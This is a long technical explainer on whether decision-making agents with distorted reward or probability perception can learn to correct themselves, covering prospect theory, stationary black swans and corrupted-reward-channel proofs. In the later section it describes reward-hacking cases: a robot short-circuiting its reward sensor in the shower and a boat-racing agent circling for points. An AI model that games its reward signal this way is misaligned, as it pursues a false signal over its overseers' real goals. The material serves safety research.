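# Whether an agent with a distorted view of reward or probability can learn to correct itself

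## What distorted perception is and what correcting it would mean

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a trading program. To choose well, it needs an accurate view of how good or bad each outcome would be and how likely each one is. It can be wrong about either. An agent that reasons faultlessly from a wrong view can still meet a disaster it thought impossible. The question is whether such an agent can discover and correct the error by learning from its own experience.

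A black swan, a term popularised by the essayist Nassim Taleb, is a rare event with very severe consequences. Most attempts to guard against black swans assume that they come from a changing world, in which old data stop being a good guide. Lee, Park and colleagues argued in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) that an agent can also meet one in a world that never changes, because it has misjudged both the chance of the event and the harm. They asked how an agent could learn to correct such a misjudgement, but left the method to future work. It is not obvious that a method exists, because the agent would have to learn from experience that it perceives through the same faulty view, and a rare event gives it few chances to learn.

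### Rewards, policies and expected utility

The standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state, such as "uninsured". The agent picks an action, the process moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent collects a reward, a number that is positive for good results and negative for bad ones. A rule for picking actions in every state is a policy. The value of a policy is the total reward that it brings on average:

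V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states and a₀, a₁, a₂ the actions. R is the reward function, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

The true reward measures how good or bad an outcome is, whether or not the agent can observe it. The observed reward is the signal the agent receives. If a doctor judges a treatment by how patients feel when they leave the clinic, that feeling is the doctor's observed reward, and it may differ a good deal from the patients' health a year later.

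Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s, applies the same averaging to a single choice. The agent assigns each outcome a number called its utility and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. It then adds up the products for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. In a Markov decision process, the reward serves as the utility.

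Lee and colleagues illustrated this with insurance. Someone faces a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and can buy full cover for 15. Going without cover costs 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 on average, less than the certain cost of 15, so an agent that counts money at face value and treats the probability as 1% declines the cover. Lee and colleagues expect most people to buy it.

### How cumulative prospect theory changes the sum

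The theory behind that expectation is cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992) presented in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. It describes how people choose, without claiming that they ought to choose that way. The calculation still involves multiplying and adding, but first a function u turns each gain or loss into a perceived value, and a function w turns probabilities into weights.

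For u, Tversky and Kahneman used a power function with separate branches for gains and losses:

u(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and u(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent below 1 means that each further unit matters a little less than the one before. The factor 2.25 is loss aversion: a loss weighs a little over twice as much as a gain of the same size. For w they used

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

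with δ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The curve lies above the true probability when p is small and below it when p is moderate or large. All these numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money.

The word "cumulative" means that Tversky and Kahneman applied w to running totals of probability. They did so because transforming each probability separately can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse in every respect. The weight of a loss is w(chance of a result at least that bad) minus w(chance of a result strictly worse). Suppose an agent faces a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 4% chance of losing 100. The larger loss gets the weight w(0.01), about 0.040, or four times its probability. The smaller loss gets w(0.05) − w(0.01), about 0.072, which is less than twice its probability. Gains work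 the same way, counted from the best result down. With a single possible loss, as in the insurance example, the weight is w(p).

With these formulas the insurance decision comes out as follows.

| Agent | Weight on the 1% loss | Value of no cover | Value of paying 15 | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate u and w | 0.010 | −10 | −15 | Declines |
| 1992 u, accurate w | 0.010 | −9.8 | −24 | Declines |
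| 1992 u and w | 0.040 | −39 | −24 | Insures |
| 1992 u, w(0.01) = 0 | 0 | 0 | −24 | Declines |

The decision to insure comes entirely from w. Loss aversion has no effect, because both options are losses and the factor 2.25 multiplies each. The curve of u makes insurance less attractive, since it shrinks the loss of 1,000 by more than it shrinks the premium. An agent with the 1992 value function insures only if its weight on the loss exceeds about 0.025. With the 1992 weight of 0.040, it would pay up to about 25.5 for cover against an average loss of 10.

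The last row is the worrying one. If w(0.01) is zero, the size of the loss has no effect on the calculation, so the agent still refuses to spend 15 when the loss is a million instead of 1,000.

Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether. Their students overweighted a 1% chance of losing $400, giving it a median valuation of −$14 when the average loss is $4. But Tversky and Kahneman vouched for their formula only between probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, so the 0.040 in the table is an extrapolation.

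Unlike the 1992 estimates, Lee and colleagues' formal definition puts w below the true probability for rare losses. If 1% counts as rare, an agent that fits this definition would turn down the insurance in their own example. It gives the loss a weight below 0.01, and its u shrinks large losses relative to small ones, so going without cover looks no worse than a certain loss of 10. The example therefore illustrates harmless overcaution, while the definition describes the dangerous error of underweighting rare losses. People make both errors, and laboratory experiments have since tied the difference partly to how people learn the odds.

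### Too little data and a distorted view

An agent can misjudge a risk even when its perception isn't distorted. Suppose the loss has a 1% chance of occurring each year and the agent estimates that chance by counting past losses. There is a 37% probability that no loss occurs in the first hundred years, in which case the agent's estimate is zero. This is estimation error, which comes from having too little data and shrinks as the agent observes more years.

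Perception error comes from seeing the data through u or w. An agent may have ten thousand years of records containing a hundred losses, correctly estimate the yearly chance of a loss at 1%, and still give the loss no weight. Another ten thousand years of similar records would not correct the error.

Lee and colleagues described three versions of the same decision process: the real one, the one the agent perceives through u and w, and the one it estimates from a finite stretch of what it perceives. More data bring the estimate closer to the perceived process, but they do not bring the perceived process closer to the real one, as a theorem in the same paper makes precise. In this account, the distortion happens before the agent learns, so its record of a bad year contains u(−1,000) rather than −1,000.

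The obvious standard for a corrected agent is accurate perception, in which u and w leave rewards and probabilities unchanged. Lee and colleagues set a lower standard, safe perception, under which there are no "S-black swans" (the S stands for stationary, meaning that the environment doesn't change). An S-black swan is a combination of state and action whose true probability is small but above zero, though w gives it no weight, and whose true reward is below the perceived reward by more than some large constant.

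An agent can therefore be safe and inaccurate. The agent with the 1992 functions, for example, overpays for insurance but never treats the loss as impossible. The standard is weaker than its name suggests, though. Because the definition requires both faults at once, an agent with an accurate u and with w(0.01) = 0 has no S-black swans and counts as safe, even though it would refuse to insure against the loss at any price.

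### When a preference is an error

A utility function u can be called distorted, as it has been so far, only if there is a true reward to compare it with. In most of economics, a utility function records what someone wants, so it cannot be mistaken. Suppose losing 1,000 would get a tenant evicted, and the tenant regards that as 5,000 times as bad as losing one unit of money. The expected loss from going without cover is then 0.01 × 5,000 = 50, far more than the premium, so the tenant is right to insure. An observer who took money as the true reward would be wrong to call the tenant's u distorted, because money is not the right measure of what the tenant wants.

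Whether choosing the safer of two bets is a mistake depends on the goal one assumes. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that find the best policy under cumulative prospect theory. One of its examples compares a safe bet, with a 95% chance of winning €20, to a risky one, with a 51% chance of winning €50, a 44% chance of losing €5 and a 5% chance of no change. The risky bet has the higher expected winnings, €23.30 against €19, but under the 1992 functions the safe bet has the higher value, about 11.07 against 10.19. Brihaye and colleagues consider the safe bet the right recommendation because they want decisions that match human preferences. On Lee and colleagues' approach, with money as the true reward, the same functions are the distortion to be corrected.

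Multiplying every value of u by the same positive number changes no choice, so a person's choices don't determine the scale of u. Lee and colleagues measure distortion by how far u(x) lies from x, and that distance depends on the scale. With the 1992 formula in dollars, u exaggerates losses below about $861 and understates larger ones. If the same formula is applied to amounts in cents, the threshold becomes about 861 cents, or $8.61, though every decision stays the same. "Understates the loss" therefore has a definite meaning only relative to a true reward on a stated scale.

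An observer also cannot identify distortion from behaviour alone. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) works out the best policy for an agent with undistorted rewards and probabilities that faces irreversible ruin if its holdings fall to zero. In one case, the agent chooses at each step between a sure gain of 1 and a gamble that gains 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, but the optimal agent takes the sure 1 in all of the 30 states nearest ruin, because one loss there would ruin it. When Chen changes the payoffs so that both actions lose on average, the optimal agent near ruin gambles instead. Anyone who saw only the individual choices would suspect the risk attitudes of prospect theory. Chen does not offer this as an explanation of human behaviour, but it means that diagnosing distortion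 requires knowing the environment as well as the choices.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found a related ambiguity when testing language models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. A preference for a small sure sum may reflect risk aversion or just little use for a large sum. Most of the newest models they tested were close to risk-neutral on gambles with even odds, but they did not test rare extremes.

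It is easier to fault w than u. Probabilities can be checked against how often things happen. Expected utility theory also puts few limits on u, but its axioms constrain how probabilities enter. The independence axiom requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when both gambles otherwise give C. A curved w violates this axiom, so one can fault it for inconsistency without first settling what outcomes are worth. This criticism is still open to dispute, since someone who rejects the axiom may regard extra weight on the worst case as a legitimate attitude to risk.

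### Three things called correction

"Learning to correct itself" can mean revising a belief, revising w or revising u, and the three make quite different demands on the agent.

Revising a belief is ordinary learning. For example, an agent that puts the chance of a loss at 0.1% might look at more records, find the loss in 1% of them and raise its estimate.

Revising w means changing how the agent uses an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman's students are a clear example, because the computer showed them both the probabilities and the expected value of each gamble. A student who treated a stated 1% as if it were 4% had no false belief about the odds, so more data on the odds could not have helped. The student would have had to compare the weights implied by their choices with the probabilities on the screen and decide that the difference was a mistake. Lee and colleagues separate distorted weights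 from false beliefs somewhat less clearly. They define irrationality as rational behaviour based on a false belief, and one of their examples is a worker in a dangerous job who has never seen an accident and so underestimates the chance of one. That worker's error may be due only to a small sample.

Revising u is the most demanding correction. Suppose an agent knows the 1% chance and weighs it correctly, but registers a loss of 1,000 as a loss of 10. It then compares an apparent average loss of 0.1 with the premium and declines the insurance. Suffering the loss does not correct the error, because the loss again registers as 10. The agent needs evidence of the true reward that has not passed through u.

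One of these repairs can also be mistaken for another. An agent with the 1992 w would give the loss the correct weight of 0.01 if it believed the chance was about 0.13%. Its insurance decisions might improve, but only because a false belief offset the distorted weighting, and the agent would make errors wherever else it used that belief, such as in forecasting how many claims to expect. Better choices are therefore weak evidence that an agent's perception has improved.

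The evidence on whether agents can make these corrections comes from mathematical proofs, laboratory experiments with people, controlled experiments with artificial learners, and records of real cases. Proofs show what is possible under stated assumptions. Experiments show what particular learners do when the experimenter knows the truth. Real cases involve higher stakes than any experiment can, but researchers can seldom isolate the cause.

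## Mathematical analysis of an agent that sees all its data through the distortion

Lee and colleagues concluded that more data cannot correct an agent's distorted view if the agent has no outside information about the distortion. This conclusion is hard to avoid for a distorted u. For a distorted w, it depends on whether the distortion acts before or after the agent counts events, and their paper is inconsistent about which.

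### Three models of the same world

Lee and colleagues compare real, perceived and estimated models that share the same states and actions. The perceived model differs from the real one because of perception error, and the estimated model differs from the perceived one because of estimation error.

In the perceived model, w acts on visitation probabilities, which measure how often the agent is in a given state and takes a given action, with later steps counting for less. Lee and colleagues connect this to the agent's record with a function h that replaces some states with others. Where an undistorted agent would record the state s and the reward r, the distorted agent records h(s) and u(r), so a year with a flood might be recorded as an ordinary year. They prove that for any w, some h can reproduce its effect, assuming that rewards can take every value within a range.

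In symbols, a state-action pair with true reward R and visitation probability P is an S-black swan if it meets both conditions below. C is the large constant from the definition, and ε is the level below which a probability counts as rare.

- High risk: R < u(R) − C
- Rare: 0 < P < ε, and including the combination does not raise the weighted running total of probability

For C = 50 and ε = 0.02, an uninsured year with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 qualifies if the agent records the loss as 100 and gives it no weight, because the agent then understates the loss by 900.

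The condition on rarity requires the event's weight to be exactly zero. A weight of one in a billion would disqualify the event, although the agent would behave almost exactly as it would with a weight of zero. The condition also requires w to have a flat stretch, which is hard to reconcile with the formal definition of w for losses, where the slope of w increases from zero probability up to the point at which w(p) = p. If "increasing" means strictly increasing, w rises everywhere and no event in any world can be an S-black swan. The definition works only if the slope can stay at zero over some range of probabilities before it starts to increase.

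### When distortion changes the best policy

Before defining S-black swans, Lee and colleagues proved three theorems about when a distorted agent still finds the best policy. In these theorems, w acts on transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to the next, rather than on visitation probabilities. The two versions can describe different agents. Suppose a disaster requires two failures in a row, each with a 10% chance, and the agent ignores any probability below 2%. If w acts on each step, the agent gives both failures some weight, but if w acts on the whole path, the agent ignores the disaster because its chance is only 1%.

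It is similarly unclear whether u should apply to each reward or to their total. A peer reviewer for the machine-learning conference ICML, assessing an earlier paper that applied cumulative prospect theory to a policy's total reward, asked whether rewards should be summed first under the theory. The reviewer also doubted that a Markov decision process has a coherent interpretation under it. The order changes the result. With the 1992 value function, one loss of 1,000 has a perceived value of about −982, while two losses of 500 add up to about −1,067 if u is applied to each separately. Cumulative prospect theory describes single choices between gambles, so anyone who extends it to a sequence has to choose when to apply u.

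Theorem 1 concerns a single step, where the reward depends only on the state and the action. The best action is therefore the one with the highest R. Since u never reverses the order of two rewards, that action also has the highest u(R), and w has no effect. The theorem covers only choices between certain rewards, so it does not apply to the insurance example, in which distortion changed the decision. Buying insurance takes two steps in this framework: the agent chooses, and then the process moves to a state in which the agent has paid the premium, suffered the loss or lost nothing. Lee and colleagues take Theorem 1 to suggest that short horizons reduce the effect of distorted perception, which is true only if the horizon is too short to include a single gamble.

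Theorem 2 extends the result to any number of steps if the world has only two states. The proof works backwards from the end. If one state is better to finish in, the best action at each step is the one most likely to lead there, and w preserves the order of the probabilities. This reasoning requires that the agent receive no reward before the last step, which Lee and colleagues assume in the proof but leave out of the theorem.

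The theorem is false without the assumption. Suppose a house has only two states, intact and flooded, and its owner's u is accurate. The owner can pay 15 now to rule out a flood, or pay nothing and face a 1% chance of a flood that costs 2,000. Going unprotected costs 20 on average, so the best policy is to pay. But an owner with w(0.01) = 0 sees a certain cost of 15 and no benefit, and doesn't pay.

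Even with the assumption restored, the proof works only if w rises everywhere. If w gives a 1% chance the same weight as no chance, the owner sees no difference between accepting free protection and refusing it, even though accepting it is better. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of w that produces S-black swans.

Theorem 3 shows that, with three states, two steps and an accurate u, the distorted agent's best policy is wrong for some combination of probabilities and rewards. Lee and colleagues prove this by contradiction, since w(p) would have to equal p if the distorted and undistorted agents agreed whatever the rewards. The insurance example is one such case when u is accurate and w is the 1992 function, which overweights rare losses. A w with the shape in the formal definition causes the opposite mistake when cover is cheap. At a price of 5 the agent should buy cover, but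 it declines because w(0.01) = 0.

So distortion can lead to a bad choice in quite small worlds, but it need not do so in any particular one. *Position* (Jin and Lee, 2025), which calls for continual stress-testing of AI systems, draws a much stronger conclusion. It restates Theorem 3 to say that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a perceived model whose best policy is catastrophic in reality, and it concludes that black swans are inevitable in complex systems. The restatement fails when every action earns the same reward, because no policy is then worse than another. Even where such a perceived model can be constructed, an actual agent may not have it.

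### Estimates that converge on the wrong value

Theorem 4 has two halves. The first says that as the record grows, the value of any policy in the estimated model converges to its value in the perceived model. The proof also gives a rate. After t observations, the probability that the estimate is off by more than e is at most

4 × exp(−t e² / 2c²)

where c depends on how steep w is and how large the perceived rewards can be. Halving the error at the same level of confidence takes four times as many observations. The calculation treats successive rewards as independent draws. In a decision process the next state usually depends on the present one, so real convergence may be slower.

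The second half concerns the gap between the perceived value and the true value, which Lee and colleagues bound from below. In simpler notation than theirs, the gap is at least some positive constant times

[(L − B) × p_min − B × p_max] × (L − B) × C / L²

L is the largest possible loss, and B is the threshold beyond which the agent understates losses by more than C. p_min is the smallest probability of any S-black swan, and p_max (written ε above) is the level below which a probability counts as rare. The formula does not include the length of the record, so more data of the same kind cannot shrink the bound.

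If L is 1,000, B is 100, p_min is 0.005, p_max is 0.01 and C is 50, the square bracket is 900 × 0.005 − 100 × 0.01 = 3.5, and the whole expression is 3.5 × 900 × 50 / 1,000,000, or about 0.16. If the threshold B rises to 600, the bracket becomes 400 × 0.005 − 600 × 0.01 = −4, and the expression falls to −0.08. Any gap is at least zero, so a negative lower bound gives no information. With these probabilities, the bound is positive only if B is below about 333. Since p_min cannot exceed p_max, the bound is never positive when B is half of L or more. Lee and colleagues say the bound holds "under specific conditions" on these quantities but do not list them.

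The size of the bound also depends on the analyst's choice of C. For an agent that registers every large loss at about half its size, C = 50 puts the threshold at a loss of about 100, and the bound is about 0.16 as before. C = 200 puts the threshold at about 400, and the bound is negative if the probabilities stay the same, even though neither the agent nor the world has changed. Lee and colleagues describe a larger C as greater distortion that raises the bound, but this holds only if B stays fixed while C grows.

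The proof has further weak points. Lee and colleagues calculate the "true" value using a safe pair of functions u and w, where one would expect undistorted rewards and probabilities. Many pairs are safe, so this value isn't unique. Accurate perception is one of them, and choosing it makes the result a statement about real losses. Lee and colleagues also subtract a second term from the first, but show only that the second is some fraction of the first. That fraction could be as large as 1, in which case the bound would vanish.

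These faults affect the formula much more than the general claim, which can be shown without a theorem. For example, an agent that ignores a 1% chance of losing 1,000 will value going uninsured at 0 instead of −10, no matter how long its record is.

An agent with this kind of gap can still make the right decision, because Theorem 4 compares two valuations of one policy, whereas regret compares the true values of two policies. If cover costs 15, the same agent declines it, which happens to be right, so it has no regret despite misjudging the value by 10. If cover costs 5, it declines again and loses an average of 5 a year compared with the best policy.

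### Two worlds that leave the same record

More data don't help because different worlds can produce identical data. For example, two agents might each face a 1% chance of a loss every year and weight probabilities accurately. One agent's loss is 1,000, but its u registers the loss as 100. The other's loss is 100, and its u is accurate. Both register small payments correctly, and each can buy full insurance for 5.

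| True loss | Recorded loss | Average true loss per year without cover | Best choice at a price of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | Buy |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | Decline |

The two agents' records look alike, with long runs of zeros, a loss of 100 about once a century, and a payment of 5 for every insured year. Any learning method turns a record into a decision, so the same method must produce the same decision from the same record, or the same probabilities of each decision if it involves chance. A longer record only makes each agent more certain that losses of 100 occur in 1% of years, which correctly describes the record in both worlds.

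This limits how well an agent can do, whatever its method, if it doesn't know which world it is in. Suppose the agent buys cover in a fraction q of years. Where the true loss is 1,000, its average regret is 5 × (1 − q) a year, because each uninsured year costs 10 on average instead of 5. Where the true loss is 100, its average regret is 4 × q a year. The best compromise is to buy in five years out of nine, which leaves a regret of about 2.2 a year in both worlds. An agent can do better in one world by favouring it from the start, but it then does worse in the other. Researchers have proved a general version of this result, a no-free-lunch theorem for agents with a corrupted reward signal.

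For w, the argument works only if the distortion acts before the agent counts events. If the agent records flood years as ordinary years, a world with floods could produce the same record as a world without them. But in Lee and colleagues' notation, the disguised flood year still carries the reward u(r) of a flood, so an agent might notice that some "ordinary" years come with unexplained losses. Lee and colleagues rule this out by treating the frequencies of rewards as distorted too.

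Lee and colleagues' proof of Theorem 4 uses a different agent, which counts perceived rewards at their true frequencies and applies w to the totals afterwards. This agent records the correct frequency and can compare it with the weight implied by its choices. Like Tversky and Kahneman's students, it would still have to treat the mismatch as an error. But it can get the evidence without outside help, which it cannot do for u.

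This difference limits how far the safe-perception standard can guide self-correction. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) set out separate conditions on u and w in *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments*, the slides for a talk on the same work. Meeting either condition is enough to leave no S-black swans, so an agent could reach the standard by correcting w, the easier of the two, and leaving u alone. The agent in the first row of the table has done this. Its weights are accurate and it has no S-black swans, yet it values going uninsured at −1, declines cover at 5 and loses 5 a year.

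In the slides, Lee and colleagues also recommend overestimating the likelihood of a dangerous event that never appears in the training data. This can protect an agent that doesn't know its own distortion, but the agent must choose how much to overestimate. An agent that registers the loss as 100 will buy cover at 5 only if it weights the 1% chance at more than 0.05. Buying is the right decision if the loss is really 1,000, but if the loss is really 100, the agent pays 5 for cover worth 1. An agent that follows this advice risks paying too much for cover in order to avoid going without cover it needs. That is sensible if a loss could ruin the agent, but expensive if the agent does it for every event it can imagine.

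### Updating the perceived model over time

In their Theorem 5, Lee and colleagues calculated how soon an agent would meet an S-black swan, but they did not offer a method for reweighting u and w. Jin and Lee addressed the reweighting a year later, using two loops that run at different speeds.

In the fast loop, the agent improves its policy within its current perceived model. In the slow loop, it revises that model when new evidence contradicts it. The aim is to adjust u and w until the perceived model matches the real one. Jin and Lee mostly have in mind a community of researchers whose shared picture of the risks changes when someone discovers a new kind of attack or failure.

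They measure progress by regret. At each update t of the slow loop, the fast loop produces policies numbered i = 1 to N. The regret of each policy is its shortfall in value from the best policy in a comparison model, and the overall measure is the average over both loops:

Regret(T) = (1/T) Σₜ (1/N) Σᵢ [ V(best policy at t) − V(policy i at t) ]

Jin and Lee call a system antifragile, Taleb's word for things that gain from disorder, if this average falls as T grows, and fragile if it rises. A system can easily pass this test without being corrected. If the gap drops from 10 to 5 after the first update and never improves again, the average is 5 + 5/T. This keeps falling as T grows, so the system counts as antifragile even though it still loses 5 at every step.

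Choosing the comparison model is a bigger difficulty. Jin and Lee allow either the true environment or the best model that the community can build. An agent with a distorted u cannot calculate its regret against the true environment without the true rewards. If it uses its own best model instead, the measure can reach zero while the real loss continues. The agent that registers 1,000 as 100 values going uninsured at −1 and buying cover at −5, so by its own calculation it has no regret when it declines cover, although its true regret is 5 a year.

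Their Corollary 3.4 does, however, supply the step missing from Theorem 4, by connecting a misjudged value to a bad choice. It uses three quantities:

- c is the least amount by which the agent misjudges the value of the policy it chooses.
- e is the most by which it misjudges the value of the truly best policy.
- d is the most by which the chosen policy appears better than the truly best one.

If c is greater than d + e, the agent's regret is at least c − d − e. In the insurance case, the agent chooses to go uninsured, which it values at −1 although the true value is −10, so c = 9. The truly best policy is to buy cover, which the agent correctly values at −5, so e = 0. Going uninsured appears better by 4, so d = 4. The regret is therefore at least 9 − 4 − 0 = 5, which equals the true regret. An agent that wrongly ignores a loss can still be right to decline expensive cover, because it has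 then chosen the truly best policy, so c and e are equal and the condition fails.

An outside observer who knows the real model can use the corollary to predict regret, but the agent cannot, because c and e both involve true values. Jin and Lee argue that c is above zero in general by citing the lower bound from Theorem 4, but they drop its negative term, leaving a constant times p_min × C. In the example with a threshold of 600, this shortened bound is 0.25, while the original is negative and so gives no information.

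Jin and Lee acknowledge that designing methods to shrink the gap systematically "remains an open problem". They give three reasons: catastrophic mistakes are rare, so feedback is sporadic; the environment may shift abruptly; and adversaries can adapt faster than the slow loop. Some of this follows from *Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024), which defined antifragility as regret that grows more slowly than the total change in the environment. Jin discussed known results showing that no algorithm can guarantee average regret close to zero if the environment keeps changing unpredictably at a steady rate. He hoped that real environments have enough structure to avoid these worst cases, but warned that assuming smooth change might exclude the surprises that matter.

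In the unchanging world of Lee and colleagues, these limits on tracking change do not apply, but the problem of the two identical records remains. An update in the slow loop requires evidence that the perceived model is wrong, and the agent's own record contains no such evidence for u.

The examples in Jin and Lee fit this difference between u and w, since their cases of successful updating are mostly about likelihood. Machine learning researchers, for instance, thought certain attacks on image classifiers were impractical until others demonstrated them. Jin and Lee also recommend stress tests and simulations, which can help in the same way by producing rare events more often. These help less with a distorted u. If the agent scores simulated disasters with the same function as real ones, it will record a thousand simulated losses of 1,000 as a thousand losses of 100.

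On rewards, Jin and Lee note that some AI researchers take extreme risks seriously while others dismiss them. They argue that at least one group must be wrong, so a permanent gap exists. That doesn't show that every group has a gap, since one may be right. But disagreement provides evidence unavailable to a single agent. If two observers of the same event record losses of 100 and 1,000 on the same scale, both can tell that at least one of them has a distorted u, though not which one.

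## Proofs about the outside information that makes correction possible

If two observers record different losses for the same flood, a third can show which is right, but only if at most one of the three is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) works out which assumptions of this kind let an agent recover the true reward, and proves that an agent with no such assumption cannot. Errors about probability are easier to repair, because an agent can compare its forecasts with what happens.

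### Why observed rewards are not enough

Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function to an ordinary Markov decision process. In each state, this function maps the true reward to the reward the agent observes, and both lie between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is. In another, from a real experiment, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled repeatedly, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. A reward distortion u is the special case in which the function is the same in every state.

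Their no-free-lunch theorem applies to an agent that knows nothing about how its reward signal is corrupted. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 0.7 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and has 100 steps to divide between them. At least two worlds fit these observations.

| World | True reward in kitchen | True reward in shower | Regret after k steps in the shower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 × k |
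| Mirror | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 × (100 − k) |

In the original world, the kitchen sensor is accurate and the shower sensor is broken. In the mirror world, the kitchen sensor shows 1 minus the true reward, and the shower really is excellent. The robot's regrets in the two worlds add up to 70 for every k, so its regret in one of them is at least 35, half that of the worst possible robot.

The general proof follows the same steps. Any world can be paired with a second one in which each true reward r is replaced with 1 − r. The second world's corruption function first turns 1 − r back into r, then does what the original function did. The two reversals cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t.

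Let M be the most that any policy earns in the original world, m the least, and G what the agent earns. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror world, the best policy earns t − m and the agent earns t − G, so the agent's regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst policy. At least one of them must therefore be half of M − m or more, so no learning method can guarantee a regret below half the worst policy's in both worlds.

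The proof requires a corruption function that can make a good outcome look worse than a bad one. Lee and colleagues' function u never reverses the order of two rewards, so it cannot produce a mirror world. It can still lead to bad choices under risk, as it did for the agent that recorded a loss of 1,000 as 100 and declined cheap insurance.

### An agent that knows its rewards may be corrupt

Everitt and colleagues tested whether an agent could protect itself by treating observed reward only as evidence of true reward. They used a much easier problem, in which the agent knows that at most q states are corrupt. It can reach every state and stay there as long as it likes. High rewards are also common, since at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and similar limits hold at other reward levels.

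They then considered two Bayesian agents, which start with a probability for each possible world and revise these probabilities as they observe more. One maximises observed reward, and the other maximises the true reward it expects. They proved in Theorem 16 that, for some sets of worlds, both agents can lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the loss is 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

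To see why, suppose there are ten rooms with true rewards between 0.1 and 1, and at most two are corrupt. The agent looks at all ten and settles in the room that seems best given its beliefs. In another world with identical observations, that room has a true reward of 0.1, and the room that looked worst has a true reward of 1. This world is also possible, because only two rooms in it are corrupt. The agent settles in the same room there and gets a true reward of 0.1 per step when it could get 1.

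The theorem describes the worst case. The second agent does as well as possible on average, judged by its own beliefs, so the theorem is alarming only if the worlds where it does badly are reasonably likely. Everitt and colleagues give a reason to think they are. Corruption that inflates a state's reward makes that state attractive, so an agent that searches for high rewards will tend to end up in corrupt states, as the boat-racing agent did.

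They also describe a partial defence that needs no extra information. A quantilising agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the very best. With a suitable threshold, its long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

where n is now the total number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. If two in ten are corrupt, it is 0.69, which is only a modest improvement on 0.9. The agent never finds out which rewards are false, so quantilisation limits the damage from distorted perception without correcting it.

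### Observing a reward from somewhere else

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If being there breaks the sensor, the agent never receives a reading that contradicts the false one. Decoupled feedback removes this limitation by letting the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful. In the formal version, the agent receives in each state a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state. The report is blank if the agent cannot observe that reward from its current state.

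Everitt and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two states, A and B, whose rewards are either 0 or 1. At most one of the states is corrupt, meaning that reports received there may be false. In both states, the agent hears that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. If either value were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt. The assumption rules that out, so the agent can conclude that the reports are true.

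Without decoupled feedback, the agent observes only a reward of 0 while in A and a reward of 1 while in B. Both readings may be right, or the sensor may be corrupt in one state, so that B is actually worth 0 or A is actually worth 1. The agent can rule out only the case in which A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, since both readings would then be wrong.

The example works partly by luck. If the reports in A and B had disagreed, the agent would have known that one state was corrupt, but not which. Theorem 19 gives conditions under which an agent can always learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time. The agent must be able to travel between any two states, and it must be able to observe each state's reward from either

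- at least one state that it knows to be safe, in the sense that all reports received there are true, or
- more than 2q states, when at most q are corrupt.

A single safe state is enough because the agent can trust the reward reports it receives there. Without a safe state, the agent can take a majority vote. If at most three states are corrupt and the agent can observe a given state's reward from seven different states, at least four of the seven reports are true, and the true reports all agree. Under the same conditions, Theorem 20 shows that the average regret of the agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero.

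"Finite" can still be very long. The proof guarantees that the expected number of steps is at most

4 × D × A^(2D) × S³

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D, the diameter, is the longest average time needed to get from one state to another by the best route. For 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 3, the limit is 4 × 3 × 4⁶ × 20³, or about 393 million steps. At one step per second, that is twelve and a half years.

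Most of this comes from the agent's crude exploration in the proof. It chooses actions at random, so its chance of picking the right one six times in a row is 1 in 4,096. An agent that already knew the routes would need fewer than 6,000 steps on average. In each state, it would need about 72 reports to hear about all 20 states, and each report would take at most about 4 steps to collect. Either way, the agent must be able to visit every state without lasting harm, which is a bad assumption if one of the states is ruin.

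Everitt and colleagues discuss three sources of decoupled feedback. Stories can describe almost any state and reach the agent in many places, so they could satisfy the majority condition. A human supervisor could evaluate situations while the agent is back in a laboratory, which could serve as the safe state. Watching a person act is less useful, because it mainly reveals the value of states close to the current one. They expect agents that combine several sources to be the safest, and note that people learn their values from all of these as well as from pleasure and pain.

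### Errors that every source shares

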